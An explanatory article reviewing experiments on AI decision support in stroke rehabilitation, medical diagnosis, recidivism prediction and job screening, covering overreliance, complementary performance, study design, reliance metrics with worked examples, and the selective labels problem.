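# AI Decision Support in Stroke Rehabilitation, Medical Diagnosis, Recidivism Prediction and Job Screening: What Experiments Show

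## What AI decision support is and why these four fields are studied

AI decision support is a system that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. For example, a stroke rehabilitation therapist watches a video of a patient raising a cup to the mouth and scores the movement, with 2 meaning a full range of motion and 0 a limited one. She also notes whether the patient leaned the trunk to raise the cup. A second tab then shows her the score that a neural network computed from the patient's joint positions, along with the three measurements that most influenced that score. If the two scores differ, she can keep hers or change it.

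Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, put seven therapists and ten people with no experience of stroke rehabilitation through this procedure. They picked the cases so that the network was wrong in five out of every eight. The therapists had nearly 13 years of experience on average, but on the cases the network got wrong, their accuracy fell after they saw its answer, by 8.6 percentage points with one kind of explanation and by 2.8 with another. Seven therapists is a very small group, but the result illustrates the basic worry that an experienced person can have the right answer and abandon it after reading wrong advice.

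### Reliance and complementary performance

Researchers can tell whether advice made an answer worse only by comparing the answer with a reference, called the ground truth. For the cup videos, the ground truth was the rating of another therapist, who had watched the recordings without any AI output. In research on recidivism, meaning whether a defendant offends again, it is often a record of whether the police rearrested the person within two years. Such records miss crimes that lead to no arrest, so they are an imperfect measure of reoffending.

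Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong; much of the medical literature calls it automation bias. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer unaided but misses it after following the AI's wrong advice. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right, as when a recruiter rejects a sound recommendation to interview someone because the CV looks odd. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as one common definition and adds that researchers have not settled on it. Under this definition, a judge relies appropriately on AI by accepting an accurate low-risk score for one defendant and setting aside another defendant's score that a clerk calculated from the wrong person's criminal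 record.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, and reliance as observable behaviour. The two can differ. A recruiter with 400 applications to read by Friday, for example, may follow the software's ranking despite having a low opinion of it. A survey showing that staff trust a new system is therefore poor evidence of whether they will catch its mistakes.

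Researchers also count overreliance in different ways. A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI reading may have dropped a correct diagnosis, or she may have been about to make the same mistake on her own. To separate these cases, Schemmer's group counts overreliance only when a person was right at first and then switched to the wrong advice, and underreliance only when a person was wrong at first and kept that answer despite correct advice. This requires a two-stage design, in which participants decide once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward. Lee and Chew collected both answers but counted every agreement with a wrong output as overreliance. Percentages from the two methods are not comparable, even when they have the same label.

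Complementary performance means that a human working with an AI does better than either the human or the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that included two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which is complementary performance. Accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews rose from 55% for people alone to 69% with the AI's advice, a large gain but still four points below the AI alone.

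Both cases would have looked like successes if only decisions with and without AI had been compared. A complete evaluation therefore compares the human alone, the human with AI, and the AI alone.

### Why a person stays in the decision

One reason for studying these fields is legal. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that humans can oversee them, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026), EU legislators amended the Act this year, parts of it already apply, and it takes full effect in 2028.

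Accountability is another reason, because a patient, a defendant or a rejected applicant may want to know who decided and why, and a hospital or court needs someone who can answer. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites safety, ethical and legal concerns as reasons full automation is often undesirable in healthcare and criminal justice.

A therapist may also know facts that the model lacks, such as an old shoulder injury that no joint sensor records. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites advice from Rastogi and colleagues not to assume that a person and a model will complement each other just because they have been put together, but to identify the source of the benefit. The person might have different information, pursue a different objective, or understand the world differently. If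 the people introducing a system cannot identify any such difference, they have little reason to expect the pair to outperform the better of the two alone.

None of these reasons guarantees that the person will catch the AI's errors. The AI Act accounts for this by requiring providers to make overseers aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context, which also cause the bias. Enforcement also looks hard because, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), there are still no clear standards for when oversight counts as effective, or when an overseer has recognised her own automation bias. An organisation could therefore assign a named human reviewer to every decision without knowing how many wrong recommendations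 that reviewer accepts.

Schemmer and colleagues distinguish an AI's systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person can learn to spot, from its random errors, which no one can learn to spot. If all of an AI's errors were random, reviewing its advice case by case could not improve accuracy. A person would do best to follow the AI every time if it was more accurate than they were on average, and never if it was less accurate. Human review improves accuracy only to the extent that the reviewer can recognise the AI's mistakes.

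Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the set-ups, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, humans with AI beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they fell 0.23 short of whichever was better in that experiment, the human alone or the AI alone. On tasks where people chose between fixed options, the shortfall was 0.27. The combination beat the humans alone by 0.46 when the humans were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI.

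The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. The results were similar, with human-AI combinations showing a gain of 0.53 over humans alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of humans or AI alone. These findings call for caution because AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction with only small human checks, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Results also varied too widely between experiments for the average to be a reliable guide to any particular clinic or court. Still, the two analyses reached similar results from largely separate evidence, and neither supports the assumption that adding a person preserves the strengths of both human and AI.

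Complementary performance, where a human-AI team does better than either alone, is possible in some conditions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports experiments with more than 1,500 participants that deliberately used AI systems about as accurate as the people, and every human-AI team did better than either alone. A 2025 paper argues in its title that *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. If so, the poor average results are partly a product of what researchers have chosen to test. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Society, describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models beat groups of either kind, because the two make different errors that cancel out. That analysis combined separate answers, so it doesn't show whether a doctor who reads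 a model's answer will make good use of it.

### The four decisions

In each of the four fields, a person with relevant training or experience makes an important decision about somebody else, and an AI system can give them a prediction beforehand. The decision can be wrong in two ways. A false positive flags a case that does not have the condition or outcome in question, and a false negative misses one that does. The harm each error causes, and who suffers it, differ a good deal from field to field.

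In stroke rehabilitation, an occupational therapist or physiotherapist judges how well a patient moves, and the AI supplies a score for the movement, sometimes with the joint measurements behind it. *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment* (2020) explains that this support is appealing because assessment depends on the individual therapist's experience and is infrequent, since therapists have little time. If the therapist flags a problem that is not there, the patient may spend scarce therapy time on a movement that needs no work. If the therapist misses a real problem, such as a patient swinging the trunk to make up for a weak arm, the patient may keep practising the wrong movement for weeks.

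In medical diagnosis, a doctor decides whether a patient has a disease. The AI may supply a probability, a mark on a scan, similar images from earlier patients or, if it is a language model, a written list of possible diagnoses. A false positive can send a healthy person for a biopsy, and a false negative can leave a cancer undetected until it is harder to treat. Doctors usually consider a missed cancer the worse error, but screening can produce many false positives because nearly everyone examined is healthy.

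In the recidivism field, a judge decides whether a defendant goes free before trial and on what conditions. The AI supplies a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to commit a crime or fail to appear in court. A judge who acts on a false positive may jail someone who would have done neither, while one who acts on a false negative may release someone who goes on to hurt another person. The second kind of error is far more likely to reach the newspapers. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which analyses a randomised trial of a pretrial risk score, reports that the recommendations did not make judges' cash-bail decisions more accurate, and that algorithms deciding alone did worse than the judges.

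In job screening, a recruiter decides which applicants go forward, and the AI supplies a score, a ranking or a recommendation for each. A "positive" means that the system or the recruiter considers the applicant suitable, so it is good news for the applicant, unlike positives in the other three fields. A false positive leads to a wasted interview or a poor hire. A false negative means that a suitable applicant is rejected, and the employer will probably never find out, because nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have performed. If false negatives are more common among women or an ethnic minority, the employer is also discriminating, whether or not anyone intended it.

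### Which decisions researchers chose to test

Researchers have given these four decisions unequal attention. Lai and colleagues surveyed over 100 papers reporting experiments with human participants, most of them from computing conferences held between 2018 and 2021, and sorted the tasks by field. Their table cites eleven papers on predicting recidivism or the outcome of bail, five on medical diagnosis (counting one on a tool that finds similar images for pathologists) and two on stroke rehabilitation. None of the papers in the table has a recruiter choosing among applicants. The nearest tasks are predicting whether an employee would be promoted and guessing a person's occupation from a short biography.

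According to Lai's group, researchers studied the fields they had data for. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of racial bias in COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, and released the records behind it. With those records, and others from the ICPSR social science archive, anyone could build a recidivism experiment without working with a court. Hiring had no comparable public dataset, although people were already worried about what AI might do there. Researchers have since studied hiring much more, in experiments with recruiters and in trials with real applicants.

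Easy access to data also shaped who took part. A researcher can show a defendant's profile to hundreds of online workers in an afternoon, but judges are few and busy. Lai and colleagues found that studies seldom recruited experts, even for tasks that required expertise, and doubted that findings from online workers would apply to judges or doctors. Raees and Papangelis, whose search ran to December 2025, found that 20 of the 22 experimental papers they reviewed on appropriate reliance still used novices.

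## Describing the decision: stakes, expertise and the source of the right answer

To judge whether an experiment with online workers applies to a court, a reader has to compare the decisions made in each, using the same terms for both. Lai and colleagues suggest describing a decision by how much is at risk, how much expertise it takes, how subjective it is, and whether the AI imitates human judgement or predicts something outside human control. They found that researchers often gave no explicit reason for choosing a task with particular characteristics. It is best to describe the task in these terms before planning the rest of a study, because these characteristics determine who can take part and what counts as a right answer.

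### Four characteristics of a decision

Risk is the harm a wrong decision can do to a person or to society. It is high in diagnosing cancer and low in recommending a film. Researchers have also tested explanations on tasks with only artificial stakes, such as predicting which foods an imaginary alien would like. Lai's group warns that findings about reliance from low-risk tasks may not hold for high-risk ones. The stakes for a participant also differ from those of the real decision, since someone who misjudges a ten-year-old court record in an online experiment harms nobody, however serious the original case was.

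Required expertise is the training or experience that a person needs to decide competently. It includes knowledge of AI as well as of the field, since an excellent pathologist may not know how to interpret a model's confidence score. Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise tend to rely too much on AI, especially as the task becomes more complex.

A decision is subjective to the extent that competent people can disagree without any of them being wrong. Judging a song recommendation is subjective because its quality depends on the listener, whereas the question of whether a borrower repaid a loan has a right answer. Accuracy can be measured only when there is a right answer, so to score a subjective decision, a researcher first has to replace it with an objective one, for example by asking which film will earn the most money instead of which is best.

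Emulation and discovery tasks differ in where the right answer comes from. In emulation, people supply the right answers and the AI learns to reproduce them, as when software learns from human labels whether a photograph contains a person. Human performance is then the upper limit. In discovery, the right answer comes from a biological or social process that the decision maker does not control, such as whether a tumour is malignant. The AI may find patterns that people have missed, and it can outperform them. People are very bad at some discovery tasks. In experiments that Lai and colleagues cite, unaided participants did little better than chance at detecting fake reviews. A person who cannot do a task well also has trouble telling whether a surprising pattern in the AI's output is real or an accident of the data.

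Tasks that need an expert can involve either emulation or discovery. Doctors apply an existing standard when they judge whether a heart rate is abnormal, so an AI that does the same is emulating them. But a doctor reading an MRI scan for prostate cancer can't directly observe whether the patient has it, so an AI that predicts the cancer is doing discovery.

### The four fields compared

| Field | Risk | Required expertise | Subjectivity | Emulation or discovery |
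|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke rehabilitation | High: weeks of misdirected therapy | Professional degree and practice with patients | Moderate: two therapists can score one movement differently | Emulation, if the ground truth is a therapist's rating |
| Medical diagnosis | High: missed disease or needless treatment | Medical degree, often specialist training | Low if a test settles the answer, higher if doctors must interpret the findings | Discovery if the ground truth is a biopsy, emulation if it is other doctors' opinion |
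| Recidivism prediction | High: needless jail, or harm to a victim | Usually legal training and court experience | Low for whether police rearrested someone, high for whether release is justified | Discovery, although the records show arrests and not offences |
| Job screening | High for the applicant, lower for the employer | Knowledge of the job; no compulsory qualification | High: employers want different things | Emulation if the AI learns from past recruiters' choices, discovery if it learns from later results |

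In Lee and Chew's experiment, the correct score for a stroke patient's movement was another therapist's judgment, and any answer that disagreed with it counted as wrong. If that therapist overlooked a slight lean of the trunk, a participant who noticed it would lose a point for a correct answer. Researchers can limit this problem by collecting ratings from several therapists and reporting how often they agree. A network trained on such ratings may still be useful, for instance when no therapist is available, but the ratings alone cannot show that it judges movement better than the people who supplied them.

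Lai's group considers emulation tasks poorly suited to studying AI advice, because people already do them well and have little to gain from help. That objection applies to the simple recognition tasks they had in mind, such as deciding whether a document is about sport. It applies less to stroke assessment, which takes years to learn and which a tired or inexperienced therapist can get wrong.

Two diagnosis experiments can use the same kind of scan but take the right answer from different sources. If an AI spots a tumour on a chest X-ray that three radiologists all missed, its answer counts as a mistake when researchers score it against the radiologists' opinion, but as correct when they score it against a biopsy.

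Researchers who study recidivism have asked participants different questions. The most common is whether the police will rearrest a person within two years. Other studies use rearrest for a violent crime, or any reoffending with no time limit. In one version, participants estimate, in steps of ten percentage points, how likely a defendant is to commit a crime or fail to appear in court if released before trial. Only that version counts a defendant who misses a hearing but never breaks the law again as a failure. Rearrest is also not the same as reoffending. Besides predicting, a judge has to decide how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail, and there is no recorded right answer to compare that decision with.

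"A good hire" is even harder to define. An employer could mean someone its recruiters would have picked anyway, someone whose manager praises her after a year, or someone who stays for five years. A salesman who brings in the most revenue but quits after eight months is a good hire if the standard is sales, but not if it is how long he stays. An AI that learns from past interview invitations emulates recruiters, including any prejudice they had, while one that learns from sales figures is doing discovery. Managers' ratings combine the two, because they describe how the person did in the job but are still somebody's opinion. A study therefore needs a written definition before it starts, or the employer can choose whichever one makes the software look best.

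### A 2019 survey of what people would delegate

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, compared decisions by asking the public how much of each they would hand over to AI. They collected 992 usable responses from the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each respondent rated one of 100 tasks for difficulty, risk and trust in the machine, then chose a level of delegation from 1 (no AI) to 4 (full automation). At level 2, a person leads and the AI assists, roughly as in AI decision support. Half the respondents imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking someone else to do it.

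When someone else would do the task, the average was 1.8 for judging a defendant's risk of recidivism, 2.0 for diagnosing cancer, 2.2 for hiring and 2.4 for diagnosing flu. Respondents who imagined doing the hiring themselves gave it an average of 1.8. None of the 100 tasks had an average that rounded to full automation. Belief in the machine's ability was the best predictor of willingness to delegate, with a correlation of 0.59 when someone else would do the task. Ratings of risk had no statistically significant relationship with delegation once Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests.

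Each average comes from only about five people, who often disagreed, so the gap between cancer diagnosis and hiring is not meaningful. The general preference for a person in charge with AI assistance is much better supported, because it appears across all the responses. But it reflects opinion in 2019 and may have changed, because AI systems have become far more capable since then and belief in their ability mattered most to the respondents.

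### Experts and their stand-ins

Professional training differs widely across the four fields. Physiotherapists and occupational therapists earn a degree in their profession and learn to judge movement by treating patients under supervision. In the United States, radiologists complete medical school, a year's internship and four years of specialist training. Most judges were lawyers first, although some American states let magistrates without a law degree set bail. Legal education does not teach how to estimate the probability of a rearrest, so a judge with expertise in the decision may have none in predicting rearrest. Recruiters need no licence, and many learn on the job.

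Decision makers in these fields also get different amounts of feedback. A radiologist can look up the biopsy result for a patient she referred. A judge may hear that a released defendant has committed another crime, but never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Reviewers do not always agree on how much expertise a task takes. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) reviews 105 articles published between 2013 and June 2023. Its supplement labels recidivism prediction as requiring expertise in two studies and none in two others. It also gives opposite labels to the two studies of screening job applicants, but labels almost all the healthcare tasks as requiring expertise. The disagreement may be partly because experimenters simplify the tasks. Anyone can form an opinion on a defendant from a profile of seven facts, but assessing a full case file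 takes more expertise.

A domain expert is a participant trained in the decision under study, and a layperson is one who is not. In the same review, 60 of 108 task evaluations used laypeople. That is a much lower share than the 20 out of 22 that Raees and Papangelis found, probably because the larger review also searched a medical database. Raees and Papangelis included only experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, so the studies with the most relevant measurements have mostly tested laypeople. In 45% of these studies, the task was unrelated to what the participants knew. Half of the papers acknowledged the limitation.

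The reason is mostly practical. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average. Researchers can recruit that many crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, but hardly ever that many radiologists. They therefore often have to accept less precise results if they want to study the right people, such as Lee and Chew's seven therapists.

Some platforms do offer professionals, but it is hard to check who they are. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) recruited doctors through Prolific for a diagnosis task, with 20 in each condition. It excluded anyone whose accuracy on their first answers was close to the 25% expected from guessing, in case they had lied about being a doctor. The remaining doctors were right 74% of the time without AI. The filter may have removed real doctors who did badly, which would make the group look better than it was, and it lets through impostors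 who did well. Checking medical registration numbers would avoid both problems.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the best test of a system for doctors is to have doctors make diagnoses with it, which they call application-grounded evaluation. When this is too expensive, they suggest having experts do a shorter or simpler version of the task, which also makes more of them willing to take part. Tests with experts in the real setting are still rare, according to *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), and using experts does not make up for a bad design. The paper criticises one experiment that compared physicians who had an AI's predictions and explanations with physicians who had neither, because any improvement could have come from the predictions alone.

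Laypeople are defensible participants when the task needs no special training, or when the researchers can teach all of it in a short session. They are also useful for comparing two versions of an interface to decide which to test with professionals. It helps to prepare them for the task. In an income-prediction experiment in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), crowdworkers could consult a document showing how often people with each characteristic earned more than $80,000. They also did 20 practice cases and saw the right answer after each.

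Twenty practice cases, however, do not give crowdworkers a radiologist's knowledge, so experiments on laypeople cannot show how often professionals will catch an AI's mistakes. A radiologist may recognise that the AI has mistaken a fold of skin for a tumour, while a crowdworker may be unable to tell them apart. Experts may not always do better, though, since the therapists in Lee and Chew's study also abandoned correct answers.

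### Comparing tasks by their complexity

Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, adapted a theory by the management researcher Robert Wood to compare the complexity of tasks from different fields, and applied it to 127 papers. Component complexity is the number of separate pieces of information a participant has to deal with. For example, a task that shows a defendant's race, gender, age, number of prior offences, charge, degree of charge and days in custody, together with the AI's prediction, has eight. Coordinative complexity is the number of steps, with each case counting as one. Dynamic complexity is how much the information or the steps can change during the task, for example because participants choose whether to see the AI's advice.

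By this count, the stroke assessment task had 25 pieces of information and 60 steps, and a job application task had 5 and 24. The average across the papers was 6.9 pieces of information. Recidivism tasks ranged from 8 to 132, although the one with 132 also asked participants about loans. Much of the variation comes from what experimenters add to the same court records. Explanations meant to make a decision easier also give participants more to read. A list of the most important features adds one piece of information, and a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would change the AI's output, adds two.

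Task complexity is worth reporting because it affects behaviour. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that complexity and uncertainty change how much people rely on an AI, but not how much they trust it. Salimzadeh and colleagues note that researchers simplify tasks or invent easy ones because crowdworkers have limited knowledge. More than 93% of the tasks with few pieces of information were low-stakes and needed no knowledge of the field.

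The counts are a seriously flawed measure of difficulty. A study of an eye-disease system in working clinics scored 1 for steps, while another diagnosis experiment scored 240, mostly because a single case can count as a step. A complicated chart can count the same as a single number. The method also ignores missing information, as Salimzadeh's group acknowledges, so a diagnosis task can look simple because the experimenter removed most of what a doctor would normally check. The counts are most useful for comparing two versions of the same task, or for noticing that an experiment gave participants six facts when the real decision involves fifty.

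The mismatch is more basic when participants do not make the decision at all. In a proxy task, they guess what the AI will predict, which tests whether they understand the model. Salimzadeh's group cites work by Buçinca and colleagues showing that results from proxy tasks do not predict results from real decisions. Proxy tasks were not rare in the papers, though the review gives their share as 14% in one place and 25% in another.

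### An experiment that raised the stakes

Salimzadeh and colleagues also found that 67.7% of studies did not specify how high the stakes of their task were. Researchers cannot ethically let participants harm a patient, so they usually create consequences with money. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of how researchers reward crowdworkers in these experiments, covers only monetary incentives because those are mostly what crowdworkers receive.

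*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested whether higher stakes make people more careful with AI advice. Participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in creatures made of blocks, using pictures presented as X-rays. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two symptoms from a list, so the task had definite right answers and a tutorial could teach it to anyone.

Johnson recruited 60 people through Prolific and kept 52 after exclusions. They diagnosed 40 pictures on their own, then the same 40 in a different order with recommendations from an AI, which was right about 28 of them. The 24 people in the low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and that they would receive a £1.50 bonus unless their accuracy fell below 75%. The 28 in the raised-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening, that treatment was invasive, and that they would start to lose a £4.50 bonus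 if their accuracy fell below 90%. Johnson ultimately paid everyone the full £4.50.

Johnson predicted that the raised-stakes group would be more accurate, follow wrong advice less often, take longer and trust the AI less. Only the prediction about time was correct. Accuracy and trust did not differ significantly between the groups, and the raised-stakes group followed wrong advice more often. He suggests that participants under pressure may have doubted their own judgement, or felt less responsible for a diagnosis that the AI had also made.

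The increase in overreliance is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because Johnson counted every wrong answer on a case where the AI was wrong, including mistakes that participants had already made on their own. When he looked only at cases where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time in the low-stakes group and 33% in the raised-stakes group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). The raised stakes also may not have felt higher, since the median rating of the task's importance was 5 out of 5 in both groups. The accuracy targets may have mattered more. A participant who needed 90% and doubted she could reach it alone would have a reason to defer to the AI, even if she did not care about the creatures.

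In the low-stakes group, people who spent longer on a case were more likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. An increase of one standard deviation in time roughly tripled the odds. In the raised-stakes group, Johnson's estimates imply almost no relationship, although his abstract says that participants deferred to wrong advice more as they took longer. If the same is true of doctors, a hospital cannot use the time they spend on each scan to tell whether they are checking the AI's answer.

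## Testing whether AI advice improves decisions

Anyone who tests AI advice in a clinic, court or recruitment office has to make the same few design choices. Each choice affects how helpful the advice appears, and some can determine whether it appears helpful or harmful.

### Comparison arms and the timing of advice

Researchers leave out the AI-alone arm more often than the other two arms of a complete evaluation. In the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, 451 experiments compared people with and without generative AI, but only 54 of them also measured the AI alone. Researchers who include this arm need to test the AI on the same cases as the people, because an accuracy figure from the developer's own tests may be based on easier cases.

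In a between-group design, some people decide with advice and others without it. This resembles ordinary use, since the advice is there from the start, but researchers can't see how it changed individual answers. A net gain of ten right answers might come from correcting ten wrong answers and losing no right ones, or from correcting thirty and losing twenty.

A two-stage design records how participants change their answers after seeing the AI's advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used one. People who have already written down an answer have thought about the case and may not want to change it, so the design may understate overreliance in a clinic where the AI's mark is already on the scan when the doctor opens it. Participants also get a second look at each case, which could improve their answers even without advice. A control group that answers twice without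 AI advice would show how much of the gain comes from looking again.

### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose a doctor judges whether each of 100 scans shows a tumour, first alone and then after seeing an AI's yes-or-no answer. Her first judgement is correct for 70 scans, and the AI's answer is correct for 80.

| Doctor at first | AI | Doctor after advice | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 58 |
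| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 |

She corrects 15 errors and abandons 5 right answers, so her score rises from 70 to 80. The advice helps her, but the AI alone also scores 80, so this is not complementary performance. Her original answer, the AI's, or both were right for 92 scans (58 + 22 + 12), so she would score 92 if she always chose correctly between the two.

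The usual measures all come from the same table:

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all cases | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |
| Switching to the right answer | Errors corrected ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first | 15 ÷ 22 = 68% |
| Switching from the right answer | Right answers abandoned ÷ cases where only the human was right at first | 5 ÷ 12 = 42% |
| Underreliance, narrow | Errors kept ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first | 7 ÷ 22 = 32% |
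| Overreliance, narrow | Same as switching from the right answer | 5 ÷ 12 = 42% |
| Underreliance, broad | Wrong final answers when the AI was right ÷ all cases where the AI was right | 7 ÷ 80 = 9% |
| Overreliance, broad | Wrong final answers when the AI was wrong ÷ all cases where the AI was wrong | 13 ÷ 20 = 65% |

Many papers report the 68% as "relative AI reliance" and the share of right answers the doctor kept, 7 out of 12, as "relative self-reliance".

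Overreliance is 42% by the narrow formula and 65% by the broad one, which also counts the eight scans that the doctor and the AI both got wrong from the start. Raees and Papangelis list a third version, which divides the 5 abandoned answers by all 34 scans on which the doctor and the AI first disagreed, giving 15%. Readers can compare two experiments only if both papers report the counts behind their percentages.

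Some papers report only how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. Here the doctor's final answer matches the AI's on 86 scans, and she switches to its answer on 20 of the 34 scans where they first disagreed. Neither number separates the 15 good switches from the 5 bad ones.

### Real and simulated AI, and how often it is wrong

Seven of those 22 experiments used a simulated AI, meaning the researchers wrote its outputs themselves. Lai and colleagues explain that with this method researchers don't have to build a model and can fully control how accurate the AI is and what kinds of mistakes it makes, but they warn that realistic model behaviour is hard to invent.

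An experiment can easily misrepresent how much the AI's mistakes overlap with the person's. If a researcher placed 20 AI errors at random among the 100 scans, the doctor would be right at first on about 14 of them instead of 12, and the best possible score would rise from 92 to 94. A real model may fail on the same blurred scans that she finds difficult, which leaves fewer of its errors that she can correct. Showing participants a real model's recorded outputs avoids this problem, as long as the researcher doesn't pick out unusual ones.

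Researchers often add extra AI errors to an experiment so that they can measure overreliance in a reasonable time. An AI that is usually right gives participants few chances to follow wrong advice. Lee and Chew, for instance, made the AI wrong in five of every eight cases.

Suppose the researcher adds 60 more scans on which the AI is wrong, so that it is wrong on 80 out of 160. The doctor behaves as before. Her first answer is right on 60% of the scans that the AI gets wrong, and she abandons 5 out of every 12 of those right answers.

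| | AI wrong on 20 of 100 | AI wrong on 80 of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 70 (70%) | 106 (66%) |
| AI alone | 80 (80%) | 80 (50%) |
| Errors corrected | 15 | 15 |
| Right answers abandoned | 5 | 20 |
| Human with AI | 80 (80%) | 101 (63%) |

Advice that raised her accuracy by ten points now lowers it by three, although the narrow formula still puts her overreliance at 42%. At these rates, the advice does more harm than good once the AI is wrong on more than about 43% of scans. Researchers who include more AI errors in a study than occur in practice should therefore report results separately for right and wrong outputs, and weight them by the AI's actual error rate.

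Even this correction assumes that people react to a wrong output in the same way no matter how many they have already seen. A doctor who notices that half the AI's answers are wrong will probably start checking all of them, while one who has seen 200 good answers in a row may stop checking. The 42% from a staged experiment is therefore a poor forecast of what a doctor would do in a clinic where the AI is wrong about one scan in fifty.

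### Feedback and the number of cases

Participants can learn when to distrust an AI only if they find out which answers were right, and most never do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro's group and found that the typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten papers included feedback on the right answer. Three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. The other seven averaged over the whole session, which can hide learning.

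In studies without feedback, the human with AI scored 0.17 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. With feedback, the pair scored 0.12 above it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with the pair scoring 0.31 below without feedback and 0.30 above with it. The reanalysis suggests that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. This is plausible, but the 0.30 gain comes from only 24 of the 370 results, and its margin of error includes zero. No study tested feedback by giving it to only some participants, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

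Feedback can also make an experiment's results too optimistic. A participant who sees the right answer two seconds after each case can learn in an afternoon what a judge might not learn in years, because judges wait months for an outcome or never hear of it. The fairest test gives participants the feedback they would get at work. A second group could get more feedback, to test whether training would help.

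The number of cases matters most for the overreliance rate. If an AI is wrong on a fifth of the 30 cases in a session, each participant sees six wrong outputs and may already have been wrong on two or three of those cases. In the worked example, the 42% is based on 12 scans, and its 95% confidence interval is about 15% to 72%.

Recruiting more participants only partly makes up for using few cases. If 300 people read the same 15 scans, the researcher learns precisely how people handle those scans, but one of the scans may be atypical. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some experiments in their 2024 analysis used as few as 15 images and others as many as 500. Their method gave more weight to experiments with less variation between participants, but did not account for how few cases some of them used.

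### The outcome measure

Accuracy counts all errors equally. Suppose the 15 errors the doctor corrected were all false alarms, and the 5 right answers she abandoned were all correct diagnoses of cancer. Her accuracy rose by ten points, but five more patients went home with an undetected cancer. Researchers should report false positives and false negatives separately, and state before the study how many false positives they consider as bad as one false negative.

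A more accurate decision may also fail to help the person it concerns, for example if a doctor finds a patient's tumour but the hospital has no free appointment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that most judged effectiveness by short-term performance on the task rather than by outcomes for patients or the health system. Most of the studies reported benefits, but these are therefore largely improvements in task performance.

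### Selective labels

For some decisions, the outcome is missing for some of the people involved. The police can rearrest a defendant only if a judge has released him, so the records show whether a prediction was right only for people whom a judge considered safe enough to release. This is the selective labels problem. In an invented example, a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and jails 40, while an AI scores all 100 without showing her the scores. The records can be used to check the AI's predictions only for the 60 she released.

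| | Released | Jailed |
|---|---|---|
| AI predicted rearrest | 10 people, 5 rearrested | 30 people, outcome unknown |
| AI predicted no rearrest | 50 people, 5 rearrested | 10 people, outcome unknown |

Among the released defendants, the AI was right about 50 out of 60, or 83%. Its accuracy for all 100 could be anything from 50% to 90%, because nobody knows whether the 40 jailed defendants would have been rearrested if released. It would be 90% if the AI was right about all 40 and 50% if it was wrong about all of them. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't narrow that range, because they also come only from people whom a judge released.

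Missing outcomes make the AI-alone arm especially hard to evaluate. If a judge jailed a man whom the AI would have released, nobody can check which decision was right. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* addresses this with a statistical framework that defines errors by what would have happened under a baseline decision. Laboratory experiments avoid the problem by using only defendants with known outcomes, so their results apply to people whom a judge has already screened.

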